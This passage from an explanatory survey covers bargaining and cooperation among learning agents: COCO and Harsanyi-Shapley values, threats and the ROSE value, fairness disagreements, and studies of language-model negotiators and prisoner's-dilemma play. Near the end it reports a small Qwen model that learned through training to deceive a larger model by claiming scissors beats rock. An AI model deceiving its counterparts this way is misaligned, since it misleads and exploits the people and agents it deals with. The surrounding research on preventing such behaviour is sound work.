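As in ordinary Q-learning, the guarantee requires the agents to keep trying every joint action in every state and to reduce the learning rate gradually. It provides little information about how fast they learn. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Common Interest and Fixed Sum Stochastic Games*, Bab and Brafman (2008) study algorithms for the same two kinds of game that Coco-Q combines and warn that convergence theorems don't indicate how well an algorithm performs in practice.

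### Paying for an open gate

Suppose player 1 can either take 2 and end the game, or open a gate. If the gate opens, player 2 receives 10 in the next round and the game ends. With γ = 0.9, that 10 is worth 9 at the start.

| Player 1's choice | Player 1 | Player 2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Take 2** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Open the gate** | 0 | 9 | 9 | −9 |

Without payments, player 1 takes the 2, and player 2 gets nothing. This is the only equilibrium, so Nash-Q and correlated-Q would both learn it.

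The highest sum of the two players' payoffs is 9. Only player 1 has a choice, so the value of the zero-sum game is the higher of the two payoff differences, which is 2. The COCO values are therefore (9 + 2)/2 = 5.5 for player 1 and (9 − 2)/2 = 3.5 for player 2. To reach them, player 1 opens the gate and player 2 pays 5.5 to player 1.

Chen and colleagues give a general rule for such payments. In each state, the players choose the joint action a* with the highest total Q value, and player i receives

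V_i(s) − Q_i(s, a*).

A negative number means the player pays. At the gate, player 1 receives 5.5 − 0 = 5.5, and player 2 receives 3.5 − 9 = −5.5. In the next round, player 2 collects the 10, and no payment is due.

Player 2 therefore pays a round before it earns anything, so it needs savings or credit. Paying about 6.11 in the next round would be worth the same to both players as paying 5.5 now. But once the gate is open, player 1 has nothing to withhold, and the COCO value of the new state is 0 for player 1 and 10 for player 2. Player 2 would then pay only if an earlier promise bound it. Paying before the gate opens carries the same risk as the vendors' morning payment, because player 1 could keep the 5.5 and also take the 2.

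Player 1 must open the gate more than once before Coco-Q learns these values. Suppose all Q values start at 0 and the learning rate is 1, which works here because nothing is random. The first time player 1 opens the gate, it earns nothing and reaches a state whose estimated value is still 0. Player 2 then receives 10, which raises the estimate for that state. Player 2's Q value for opening the gate rises to 9 only when player 1 opens it a second time. If player 1 has also tried taking the 2 by then, Coco-Q computes values of 5.5 and 3.5.

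When the next state is random, the payment formula uses the expected outcome, and the payments always add up to 0. The players could instead adjust each payment to the state they actually reach, so that each player always gets exactly the promised value. Those payments would add up to 0 only on average, so somebody would have to cover the shortfall when the state reached is worse than expected.

### Groups of players

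With more than two players, groups can threaten each other too. For any group I, let v(I) be the minimax value of a zero-sum game in which I acts as one player against everyone else, and its payoff is its members' total minus the others' total. For the group of all n players, v(I) is simply the highest total they can earn. The Harsanyi–Shapley value of player i is

HS_i = (1/n) Σ v(I) / C(n − 1, |I| − 1),

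where the sum runs over all groups that include i. The number C(n − 1, |I| − 1) counts the groups of the same size as I that include i. The formula therefore averages v over player i's groups of each size, and then averages over the sizes. With two players it gives the COCO value.

In an earlier version of the paper by Chen and colleagues, Kuhnle, Richley and Perez-Lavin (2023) illustrate the formula with a tall player who can reach 2 bananas alone, or 4 by standing on a short player's shoulders. With one short player, the tall player's value is 3 and the short player's is 1. Now add a second short player who could help instead:

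| Group | v |
|---|---|
| **Tall player alone** | 2 |
| **One short player alone** | −4 |
| **Tall player and one short player** | 4 |
| **Both short players** | −2 |
| **Everyone** | 4 |

The tall player's value is (2 + 4 + 4)/3 = 10/3. The two pairs that include a given short player average (4 − 2)/2 = 1, so each short player gets (−4 + 1 + 4)/3 = 1/3. The tall player gains because it can do without either one of the short players.

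### Two extensions to stochastic games

Chen and colleagues extend the formula to stochastic games in two ways:

- **HS-S** solves a separate zero-sum stochastic game for each group against everyone else, over the whole future. It then applies the formula to the results in each state.
- **Coco-S** applies the formula directly to the stage game in each state, using the players' own values for the next states. It generalises Coco-Q.

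The two agree for two players because only the total and the difference between the players matter, and the players' two values determine both. With three players, four numbers matter: the total and one difference for each way of setting a single player against the other two. Three values cannot determine four independent numbers, so Coco-S loses some information about the groups' long-run threats whenever it uses the values of a later state.

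Chen and colleagues give an example with γ at 1/2. In each round, player 1 decides whether to stay in a state where nobody earns anything or to move everyone permanently to another. The other state pays 1 per round to player 1, −2 to player 2 and 1 to player 3. The values in the starting state are:

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HS-S** | 1.33 | −1.67 | 0.33 |
| **Coco-S** | 1.25 | −1.75 | 0.50 |

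The gap comes from the contest between player 3 and the other two. If players 1 and 2 never move, player 3 has no advantage over them, so HS-S sets v for player 3 alone to 0. In Coco-S, players 1 and 2 can threaten to stay put for only one round, after which all three receive their usual values. Player 3's advantage is then ½ × (0.50 − 1.25 + 1.75) = 0.5. Because this threat is weaker, player 3's value is higher in Coco-S than in HS-S.

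Threats could also last for an intermediate number of rounds. Chen and colleagues define a family of values for threats of different lengths, in which Coco-S is the value for one-round threats. They expect these values to approach HS-S as the threats grow longer.

They also prove that HS-S is the only rule that satisfies these axioms:

- The values add up to the highest total the players can earn.
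- Interchangeable players have equal values.
- A player who never earns anything and never affects anything has a value of 0.
- The value of two independent games played together is the sum of their separate values.
- If no group has an advantage over the remaining players in any state, all players have equal values.

Coco-S violates the last of these. In another three-player example, no group has a long-run advantage, and HS-S gives each player 13.57. Coco-S gives 13.92 to the player with the most influence over the next state, and 13.37 and 13.42 to the others. But Coco-S satisfies Markov consistency, an axiom that HS-S violates. This axiom requires each state's values to follow from its stage game and the players' values in the next states.

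HS-S always gives a single answer, because each of its zero-sum games has only one value. Agents can learn those values by running minimax-Q for each group. For Coco-S, Chen and colleagues prove that a solution always exists, and that it is unique for two players with any number of states and for three players with two states. They conjecture that it is always unique. More than 2,500 random games with three or four players and up to eight states met a condition that would guarantee uniqueness. Uniqueness does not prove that repeated updates will reach the solution, although they did in all the experiments.

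HS-S also gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee alone against hostile opponents. Chen and colleagues don't claim this for Coco-S, but it follows from an inequality in their existence proof. Even with this guarantee, a player can sometimes do better without any agreement. In the earlier lawn example, the neighbour with the broken sprinkler gets 5 in the Nash equilibrium but has a COCO value of 3.

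### Races on a grid

Sodomka and colleagues compared the strategies that Coco-Q learned with those of earlier multi-agent Q-learning algorithms on a set of examples. Chen and colleagues extended grid games from this literature to three and four players. They gave every algorithm the rules of the game and calculated the values directly, so their experiments compare the solutions but do not test whether the algorithms can learn them from experience.

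All players move at the same time. A move subtracts 1 from a player's reward, waiting subtracts 0.1, and reaching a goal usually adds 100. The game ends as soon as anyone reaches a goal, so the players can all score only if they arrive together.

In the Prisoners game, each of four players has a private goal at the end of a hallway, and there is a shared goal in the centre. Under correlated-Q, all four head for the shared goal, and each wins a quarter of the time and expects to earn 24. HS-S and Coco-S agree exactly in this game. Under both, one player first pays the others to move away from the shared goal, the others then pay that player to wait, and all four reach their private goals together. Correlated-Q converged only in this game and a repeated game of chicken. In chicken, both players cooperated only half the time under correlated-Q, but always did under HS-S and Coco-S.

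HS-S and Coco-S differ more when one player has a head start. In the Coordination game, player B is closer to its goal than A and C are to theirs, and A and C need B to wait while they pass each other. Over the whole game, A and C pay B a total of 64 under HS-S and 88 under Coco-S. In the first state, when B waits, A and C each pay it 7.6 under Coco-S. Under HS-S, B makes a small payment instead, even though it is the one giving something up. Chen and colleagues find the Coco-S payments more intuitive. These payments are easier to explain one state at a time, but that does not make the final division fairer.

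The choice can matter a lot in the Friend-or-Foe game. Players A, B and C start next to a shared goal worth 100, and each is three steps from a private goal worth 1,000. Player D starts two steps from the shared goal and can end the game by reaching it before the others reach their private goals.

| | HS-S | Coco-S |
|---|---|---|
| **D pays the others in the first state** | 349 | 710.5 |
| **The others pay D in the second state** | 998.4 | 998.4 |
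| **D's value at the start** | 747.2 | 385.8 |
| **Value to each other player** | 780.6 | 901.0 |

D first pays the others to leave the shared goal, and they then pay D not to spoil the game. Chen and colleagues explain that D pays more under Coco-S because it has no power in the first stage game. As at the gate, D has to pay with money that it will receive only later, in this case one move later, and the amount is several times the value of the only goal it can reach.

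The number of groups doubles with each extra player, so Chen and colleagues also estimate both values from random samples of groups. They prove that the sample size needed for a fixed accuracy grows only slightly faster than the square of the number of players. In a 12-player game, sampling 3,000 groups cut the computing time by more than a third, and the largest errors were 0.33 for HS-S and 0.13 for Coco-S.

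This is a weak test of how well the method scales. With 12 players there are only 4,096 possible groups, and opposing groups have equal and opposite values, so an exact calculation needs to solve at most 2,048 games. Only three of the 12 players had a choice to make. If all 12 did, each game's payoff table would also grow exponentially with the number of players, and sampling groups would not prevent that growth.

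### What agents must observe

An agent that uses minimax-Q or friend-or-foe-Q needs to see the other players' actions but only its own rewards, because each algorithm has a built-in assumption about what the others want. Nash-Q, correlated-Q and Coco-Q require everyone's rewards, and Coco-Q also requires those rewards to be in a common unit.

Two agents that observe the same actions and rewards can each run Coco-Q with the same settings and compute the same payments. They still need a convention for choosing between joint actions that tie for the highest total, or they may fail to coordinate. Kuhnle and colleagues assume a central algorithm that has full information and leave decentralised learning and incomplete information to future work.

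If rewards are private, the agents have to report them, and both have reasons to lie. Suppose player 1 in the gate example claims that it could take 8 instead of 2. The highest sum is still 9, but the difference rises to 8, so player 1's payoff rises from 5.5 to 8.5. Player 1 then opens the gate as agreed, so nobody finds out that it could have taken only 2.

Player 2 can gain by understating its reward. If it reports 3 instead of 10, opening the gate appears to be worth 2.7. That is still more than 2, so player 1 opens the gate, and player 2 pays only (2.7 + 2)/2 = 2.35. Its true gain is 9 − 2.35 = 6.65, compared with 3.5 if it reports honestly.

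This lie is easier to prevent, because player 2 does receive the 10. If both players can observe it, they can base the payment on the actual amount. Kalai and Kalai's contract from the previous section works this way, but the players can't set its fixed payment without knowing what player 1 gave up. Occasional exploration could reveal this, but only if player 2 can see player 1's rewards.

If both players tell these lies at once, the agreement fails. Taking the smaller reward then appears to be worth 8 and opening the gate only 2.7, so Coco-Q recommends that player 1 end the game. Player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets nothing, just as they would have without an agreement.

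## What happens when agents make threats or disagree about a fair split?

The COCO value depends on what each player could do to the other if they failed to agree, so players with more power to cause harm get more. Even without threats, bargaining can fail when both agents want a deal but have different standards of fairness.

### Paying to avoid harm

Suppose player 2 can either leave player 1 alone or harm it. Player 1 can only decide whether to pay.

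| Player 2's choice | Player 1 | Player 2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leave player 1 alone** | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| **Harm player 1** | −10 | 4 | −6 | −14 |

The highest total payoff is 20 and player 2 can force a difference of −14, so the COCO value is (20 − 14)/2 = 3 for player 1 and (20 + 14)/2 = 17 for player 2. Player 1 pays player 2 a sum of 7, and player 2 does not use its harmful option. Without that option, the value would be (10, 10). Player 2 therefore gains 7 from having the option, even though using it would lower its own payoff by 6.

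If a threatened harm would lower the victim's payoff by h and the threatener's by c, the victim pays the threatener (h − c)/2 whenever h is larger than c. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, gives the example of an option that its owner doesn't care about and that the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid. Having that option is worth $500 to its owner.

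### When a threat is credible

If the players meet only once and cannot commit in advance, the threat is not credible. If player 1 refuses to pay, player 2 gets 10 by leaving player 1 alone and 4 by carrying out the threat, so it leaves player 1 alone.

Suppose instead that player 2 can first commit to harming player 1 unless it receives 7. Player 1 would then rather pay and end up with 3 than be harmed and end up with −10. It would even pay 19 if player 2 demanded it. The payment is 7 here because the COCO value assumes that the players split the gain from avoiding the threat equally.

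Player 1 can also commit itself, by making it impossible to pay:

| | Player 2 commits to the threat | Player 2 makes no threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 will pay if threatened** | 3, 17 | 10, 10 |
| **Player 1 will never pay** | −10, 4 | 10, 10 |

In one equilibrium, player 2 threatens and player 1 pays. In another, player 1 never pays and player 2 doesn't threaten. Whoever visibly commits first gets the outcome they prefer, but if both commit at once, player 2 carries out the threat and both lose. Player 1 doesn't have to refuse every time to make threats unprofitable. Player 2 gets 17 if a threat works and 4 if it fails, so it is enough for player 1 to refuse with a probability above 7/13, or about 54%.

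Repetition can make the threat credible without a formal commitment. Suppose player 1 pays 7 every round, and player 2 harms player 1 for one round whenever it misses a payment. If player 2 doesn't carry out this threat, player 1 stops paying for good. After a missed payment, player 2 earns 4 now and 17 in every later round if it carries out the threat, or 10 in every round if it backs down. It will carry out the threat if its discount factor is at least 6/13, or about 0.46. But player 1 never paying is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are.

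Another approach is to make failed threats less damaging. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that someone gives their agent so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the person really cares about. For example, player 1's agent could treat a threat by player 2 to burn 6 of player 2's own money the same as the threat to harm player 1. Player 2 could then make the harmless threat and still collect its payment, but if the bargaining failed, player 1 would keep its 10. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried four ways of making language-model agents respond equally to both kinds of threat. Scaffolding, which is extra code and processing steps around the model, worked best, and fine-tuning also worked better than simple prompting.

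### The ROSE value

Diffractor objects that if everyone expects to divide gains by the COCO value, everyone has a reason to invent nastier ways of hurting the others, even if nobody ever uses them. Diffractor blames the axiom that losing an action never raises a player's value. Losing an action can help in the game of chicken, where a driver whose car never had a steering wheel can only go straight, so a sensible opponent swerves. If the car has a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that the driver sometimes swerve too. You might also pay someone who can't avoid hurting you without the payment, but that doesn't give you a reason to pay someone who could simply choose not to hurt you.

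Diffractor first suggested that players who fail to agree should fall back on a correlated equilibrium, and that an agreement should split the gains over that equilibrium equally. In the harm example, player 2 would leave player 1 alone, so the result is (10, 10). But many games have several such equilibria, and the players may disagree about which to use. The result can also change abruptly. If player 2 earned 10.01 instead of 4 by harming player 1, the fallback would become (−10, 10.01), and an equal split of the gains would give roughly (0, 20).

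Diffractor later proposed the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction", which avoids both problems in games with payments. Imagine that a coin toss gives one player the initiative. That player commits to a strategy, expecting the other to reply in its own interest, and pays the other just enough to choose the reply with the highest total instead. The most player 1 can earn this way is

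S₁ = max over x of [max over y of (U₁ + U₂) − max over y of U₂],

where x is player 1's strategy, y is player 2's reply, and U₁ and U₂ are their payoffs. The player without the initiative then proposes the best joint outcome, with total M, and keeps everything above S₁. Defining S₂ in the same way and averaging over the coin toss gives

player 1: ½M + ½(S₁ − S₂); player 2: ½M + ½(S₂ − S₁).

The first half of the ROSE value is the same as in the COCO value. The second half compares how much each player can earn with the initiative, instead of how well each would do in a fight. In the harm example, S₁ and S₂ are both 10, so the ROSE value is (10, 10), no matter how severe the harm is. If player 2 earned 10.01 by harming player 1, the ROSE value would be (9.99, 10.01).

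With more players, the ROSE value averages over every order in which they could have the initiative. Diffractor proves that the values add up to the highest possible total and that each player gets at least what it could guarantee alone. The values stay the same if players gain the power to destroy each other's payoffs without reducing their own. For games where one player acts and the other can only pay, Diffractor also shows that no other rule satisfies a short list of axioms, but the case for the general formula is less complete.

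The ROSE value has costs, which are visible in two examples from earlier sections:

| Game | COCO value | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm** | 3, 17 | 10, 10 |
| **Open gate** | 5.5, 3.5 | 2, 7 |
| **Hot-dog vendors** | 95, 145 | 65, 175 |

At the gate, player 1 gives up 2 so that player 2 can earn 9, and under the ROSE value player 1 only gets its 2 back. A rule that doesn't reward players for being able to harm others can also fail to reward them for being able to help. The vendors would earn 50 and 100 without an agreement, so vendor 1 gets only 15 of the 90 they gain by cooperating.

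Some threats still work. Suppose player 1 can keep 10 for itself or share, in which case player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 5. The ROSE value is (10, 0). If player 2 acquires a device that destroys the 10 when player 1 keeps it but does nothing when player 1 shares, the ROSE value becomes (7.5, 2.5), because the device makes sharing player 1's best reply when player 2 has the initiative. The COCO value moves further, from (10, 0) to (5, 5).

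### The case for counting threats

A comment on Diffractor's post defends threats with an argument from updateless decision theory, which holds that an agent should choose the best overall policy, including what to do if bargaining fails, and stick to it. A policy of going straight when bargaining fails can give a higher payoff overall, even though a crash would be bad for the agent, so it isn't absurd to assume that agents would do it. The comment adds that if the fallback is a Nash equilibrium, agents gain by changing their preferences beforehand so that they really want to carry out the threat.

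The point about preferences is a good objection to falling back on an equilibrium. In the harm example, an agent that came to value harming player 1 at 10.01 would raise its share from 10 to about 20 under the equilibrium fallback, but would gain only 0.01 under the ROSE value. The argument about policies is less decisive, because refusing to pay is also a policy. Neither that argument nor the payoff table determines which player gets to commit first.

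There is also a mathematical argument for basing the split on threats. *Cooperative networks and Hodge-Shapley value* (2022) reports Kohlberg and Neyman's proof that only the threat-based value satisfies five axioms similar to those listed earlier for HS-S. The ROSE value satisfies all of them except balanced threats, the axiom about games in which no group has an advantage.

Someone whose opponent can already commit to a threat has to take the threat seriously, whatever the best rule would be. But a developer choosing a rule for many agents should also consider which capabilities the rule will encourage them to develop, and on this point Diffractor's objection seems right to me.

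### When agents have different standards of fairness

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study agents that both want to cooperate but disagree about how. One of their games is an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to attend the same concert:

| | Partner picks Bach | Partner picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
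| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Choosing Bach gives the highest total payoff, choosing Stravinsky satisfies the egalitarian rule described earlier, and tossing a coin between them satisfies Nash's rule. All three choices are defensible, but if one agent insists on Bach and the other on Stravinsky, both get 0. The game isn't a social dilemma, because neither agent can gain by causing a mismatch.

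Payments wouldn't necessarily help. The COCO and ROSE values both select Bach, but player 1 would pay 1.5 under COCO and 0.5 under ROSE. Two agents that follow different rules would still have to agree on the payment.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents in a repeated version of this game, in the prisoner's dilemma, in the Coin Game and in an asymmetric Coin Game. In the asymmetric version, the players get the highest total reward by always collecting a shared coin together, but one player benefits more. A fairer arrangement lets the other player sometimes take a coin of its own without being punished. Some agents used LOLA, the shaping method described earlier. Others used a form of Lerer and Peysakhovich's tit-for-tat agent, with a cooperative policy that maximised either the total reward or the total reward minus a penalty for inequality.

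Stastny and colleagues then paired agents that had trained separately, as agents from different companies would have. In the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, they usually still cooperated. In the asymmetric games, cooperation fell slightly when both agents had the same standard of fairness and sharply when they had different ones.

In the results for the tit-for-tat agents in the asymmetric Coin Game, a score of 0 means that cooperation failed, and 1 means that the outcome was ideal by one of the two standards. Flexible agents could use either standard.

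| | Partner: total | Partner: equality | Partner: flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Equality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Flexible** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Different standards led to a very low score of 0.12 in one arrangement but did no harm when the agents swapped standards, where the score was 0.92. This is probably because each agent's standard favoured itself in the first case and the other agent in the second.

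A flexible agent first checks whether its partner is following the other standard. If so, it picks a standard again at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits neither standard. Making only one agent flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible.

Flexible agents can also be exploited. A flexible agent that meets a stubborn one follows the stubborn agent's standard, so each developer has a reason to build a stubborn agent and hope that the other builds a flexible one. Stastny and colleagues show that this problem is hard to avoid. Suppose player 1 follows an equilibrium strategy for Bach and player 2 follows one for Stravinsky. Player 1 cannot average more than 2, or it would have a reason to deviate from the Stravinsky equilibrium. Similarly, player 2 cannot average more than 1, or it would have a reason to deviate from the Bach equilibrium.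 Any pair of strategies that did better would include at least one that could be exploited.

These agents knew each other's rewards and chose between standards the researchers had written. Later work has studied the problem in language models. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), a benchmark based on the board game Diplomacy, has a version in which two players border the same neutral province. Giving the province to either player is an efficient equilibrium, but each player would prefer to get it. In a game from *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), two players divide a set of disks without communicating, and both are penalized for every disk on which their choices conflict. Against recorded human choices, the open-weight model GPT-oss-120B did about as well as a cooperative player.

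### Language models at the bargaining table

When language models can talk, they nearly always reach an agreement. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between a seller and a buyer who privately knew whether demand was high or low. The two agents took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and got nothing if they failed to agree. In the main experiment, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each negotiated against a copy of themselves. They agreed in 98.9% of cases and captured 95.4% of the highest possible surplus. But they averaged about three rounds, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium, and lost about a third of the surplus once the cost of delay stated in their prompts was included.

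The worst either side could do to the other was walk away, so the COCO value, ignoring delay, would give each half. Buyers received an average of 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The models also responded less to differences in patience than theory predicts. When the seller was much more patient, the buyer should have received about 13% but got 40%. When the buyer was much more patient, it should have received about 91% but got 71%.

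To see whether a stronger model gains at a weaker one's expense, Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini:

| Seller | Buyer | Seller's share | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | GPT-5.2 | 62.1% | 37.9% |
| **GPT-5.2** | GPT-5-mini | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | GPT-5.2 | 47.7% | 52.3% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 41.9% |

Averaged over the buyer and seller roles, GPT-5.2 took about 59% of the surplus against its weaker partner. The gaps between different companies' top models were similar. On the same average, Gemini 3 Pro took about 56% against GPT-5.2 and 59% against Qwen3-Max. Qwen3-Max got only 27% as a seller against the other two, but about 60% as a buyer.

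Weaker models also made worse mistakes. The least capable model from each company took part in deals that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, although the prompts told the models to reject such deals. The rate was 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for the top ones. Almost all of these deals involved two older models that do not reason before answering, so the problem may already be disappearing.

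Anthropic found a similar advantage with real goods in *Project Deal* (2026), where Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. Two of the four versions of the market used only Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In the version that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

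For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are substantial differences given the median price of $12. But participants rated deals by the two models as equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was neutral. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. People represented by a weaker agent may therefore not notice that they are getting worse deals.

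Understanding the other side better doesn't seem to be enough to gain an advantage. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what their partners wanted. The agents modelled these preferences accurately but did not reliably get better deals, and the final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. This fits Liang and Xu's finding that Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest negotiator across companies, opened by claiming 82–92% of the surplus. Some models also concede easily. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), agents based on GPT-4o earned about as much as humans by making concessions to get their offers accepted. Purpose-built statistical agents earned more than either.

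Instructions can also matter, depending on what they change. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices set by people who gave that instruction. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the stated cost of delay affected the split more than which of a company's models acted as buyer or seller. Telling an agent how long it can wait may be more useful than telling it to bargain aggressively.

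## Do language-model agents cooperate, and do contracts help them?

Unlike the small agents in earlier sections, which had to learn everything from play, a language model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing, probably including discussions of the prisoner's dilemma. Its behaviour in a game depends on that training, its prompt, and any further reinforcement learning in the game. People can also change the game, for example by letting agents sign contracts.

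### What models bring from training

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven companies on 38 games. The prompts labelled the actions with neutral letters and stated the number of rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma and related games, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play the prisoner's dilemma once.

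Three models illustrate the range of behaviour in ten-round games:

| Cooperation rate | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First round** | 99–100% | 87% | Under 3% |
| **Last round** | 57% | 0% | Under 3% |
| **After the partner cooperated** | 93% | 78% | 2% |
| **After the partner defected** | 5% | 3% | 1% |

When players know which round is the last, backward induction predicts that they will defect in every round. Gemini 3 Pro defected as predicted only in round 10, the last round, when nobody could punish it afterwards. Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that they may not apply backward induction. Claude's cooperation rate fell from nearly 100% to 57%, but this may have little to do with the end of the game, because some of its opponents defected and it rarely cooperated after a defection.

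The nine most capable models played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, facing each one once per game. The other 16 also played against each other, so comparisons between the two groups partly reflect the difference in opponents.

Cooperation also changed sharply between versions. It fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% in Gemini 3 Flash. Even the fall to 1.5%, which made cooperation 33 times rarer, only doubled defection, from about 50% to 98.5%. Affonso mistakenly describes a similar OpenAI upgrade as making defection 33 times more frequent.

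Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, ran a tournament between language models and 240 classical strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Games either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. They report that the models did at least as well as the best classical strategies, usually cooperated first, retaliated against defection and sometimes forgave it.

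This tournament is weak evidence. The prompt named the game, and the paper does not name the models. It measures success partly by wins, although tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner in a match. It also contradicts itself on whether the models adapted faster than its ten human participants. Some of the figures look impossible. With these payoffs, a player who cooperates in 81% of rounds can average at most 3.37, but the paper reports 4.25.

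*Social Priors* (2026) provides more direct evidence that training shapes cooperation. It placed five language-model agents in a shared fishery. Groups of four ordinary agents and one trained to be antisocial never kept the fishery going for the full 12 months, although groups of only ordinary agents could. In one run, the antisocial agent caught 30 tons in the first month while the others caught 10 each. When they objected, it agreed to a limit of 10.

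### What the prompt asks for

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points. In games played only once, the five newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned before answering. The older GPT-4o often cooperated.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the five, yet it cooperated about 70% of the time in Affonso's experiments. The instruction to maximise points may explain part of the difference, but Affonso's games were also repeated, which gives even a selfish player a reason to cooperate. Affonso planned to vary the stated goals and cover stories but did not do so at scale.

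### What reinforcement learning adds

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models on three games, each lasting ten rounds:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** The payoffs are the usual 3, 1, 5 and 0. The prompt calls the actions A and B and does not name the game.
- **Split No-Comm.** Two agents divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to each agent, and both can see all the values. If their demands for an item exceed the supply, they share it in proportion to what they asked for.
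- **Trust-and-Split.** Two agents divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each sends one message before they make their demands.

In Trust-and-Split, the best joint strategy is to tell the truth and give all the coins to the agent with the winning hand. That agent gets 100 and the other gets nothing, so each averages 50 over many rounds. If both always demand everything, they get five coins each. Those coins are worth 50 to the agent with the winning hand and 5 to the other, so each averages 27.5.

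An agent with the losing hand therefore gains 5 by demanding everything, while its partner loses 50. If this ended cooperation for good, the greedy agent would lose 22.5 in each later round, so it would do better to cooperate at any discount factor above about 0.18, and training used 0.96.

Ordinary reinforcement learning nevertheless made models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families greedy in all three games. Each model played copies of itself, and the algorithm reinforced moves that led to a higher return than the average of comparable games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated some of the time at first and then stopped. In Trust-and-Split, they learned to report their hands honestly and then demand all the coins.

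Training against a fixed partner also produced deception. Piche and colleagues trained a small Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, and the small model learned to exploit the larger one. In some games, the Qwen model claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. A single training run against GPT-5 Nano gave a similar result.

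### Advantage Alignment

To prevent this, Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, an opponent-shaping method originally designed for small networks. An agent's advantage in a round, A₁(t), is how much better its return from that round onwards is than the average in comparable games. Ordinary training reinforces a move in proportion to A₁(t). Advantage Alignment uses

A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k),

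where A₂(t) is the partner's advantage, the sum runs over earlier rounds k, and β sets the strength of the extra term. If the agent has done well so far, the extra term reinforces moves that help the partner. If it has done badly, the term reinforces moves that hurt the partner.

Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +3 for its partner. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the values used for the prisoner's dilemma, an advantage of +2 in the only earlier round adds 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × 0.9 × 2 = 2.43. The total is −1 + 2.43 = +1.43, so training makes cooperation more likely. If the earlier advantage was −2, the total is −1 − 2.43 = −3.43, and training makes cooperation less likely.

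The update requires both agents' rewards during training, but the trained agent needs only what it observes in the game. Piche and colleagues also had agents play half their training games against earlier versions of themselves, to keep them from adapting only to their latest version.

Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct was trained eight times on each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents generally cooperated with copies of themselves and with unconditional cooperators. Against constant defectors, they lost little more than the first round. In three runs used to test the parts of the method, they averaged 2.96 per round with copies of themselves, compared with 1.0 when β was 0.

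The average payoffs per round in the other two games, with the first agent's payoff first, were:

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| **Advantage Alignment and itself** | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| **Advantage Alignment and cooperator** | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| **Advantage Alignment and defector** | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| **Cooperator and defector** | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
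| **Defector and itself** | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

The trained agents lost little to defectors, but they took more than an equal share from unconditional cooperators, especially in Split No-Comm. When Piche and colleagues trained a new selfish agent against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent in Trust-and-Split, the new agent learned to cooperate because exploitation didn't increase its reward.

The method is not yet reliable. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. Since greedy pairs average 27.5, the other six must have averaged about 46 out of 50. A different model, Olmo3 7B, began producing malformed output in all three of its runs.

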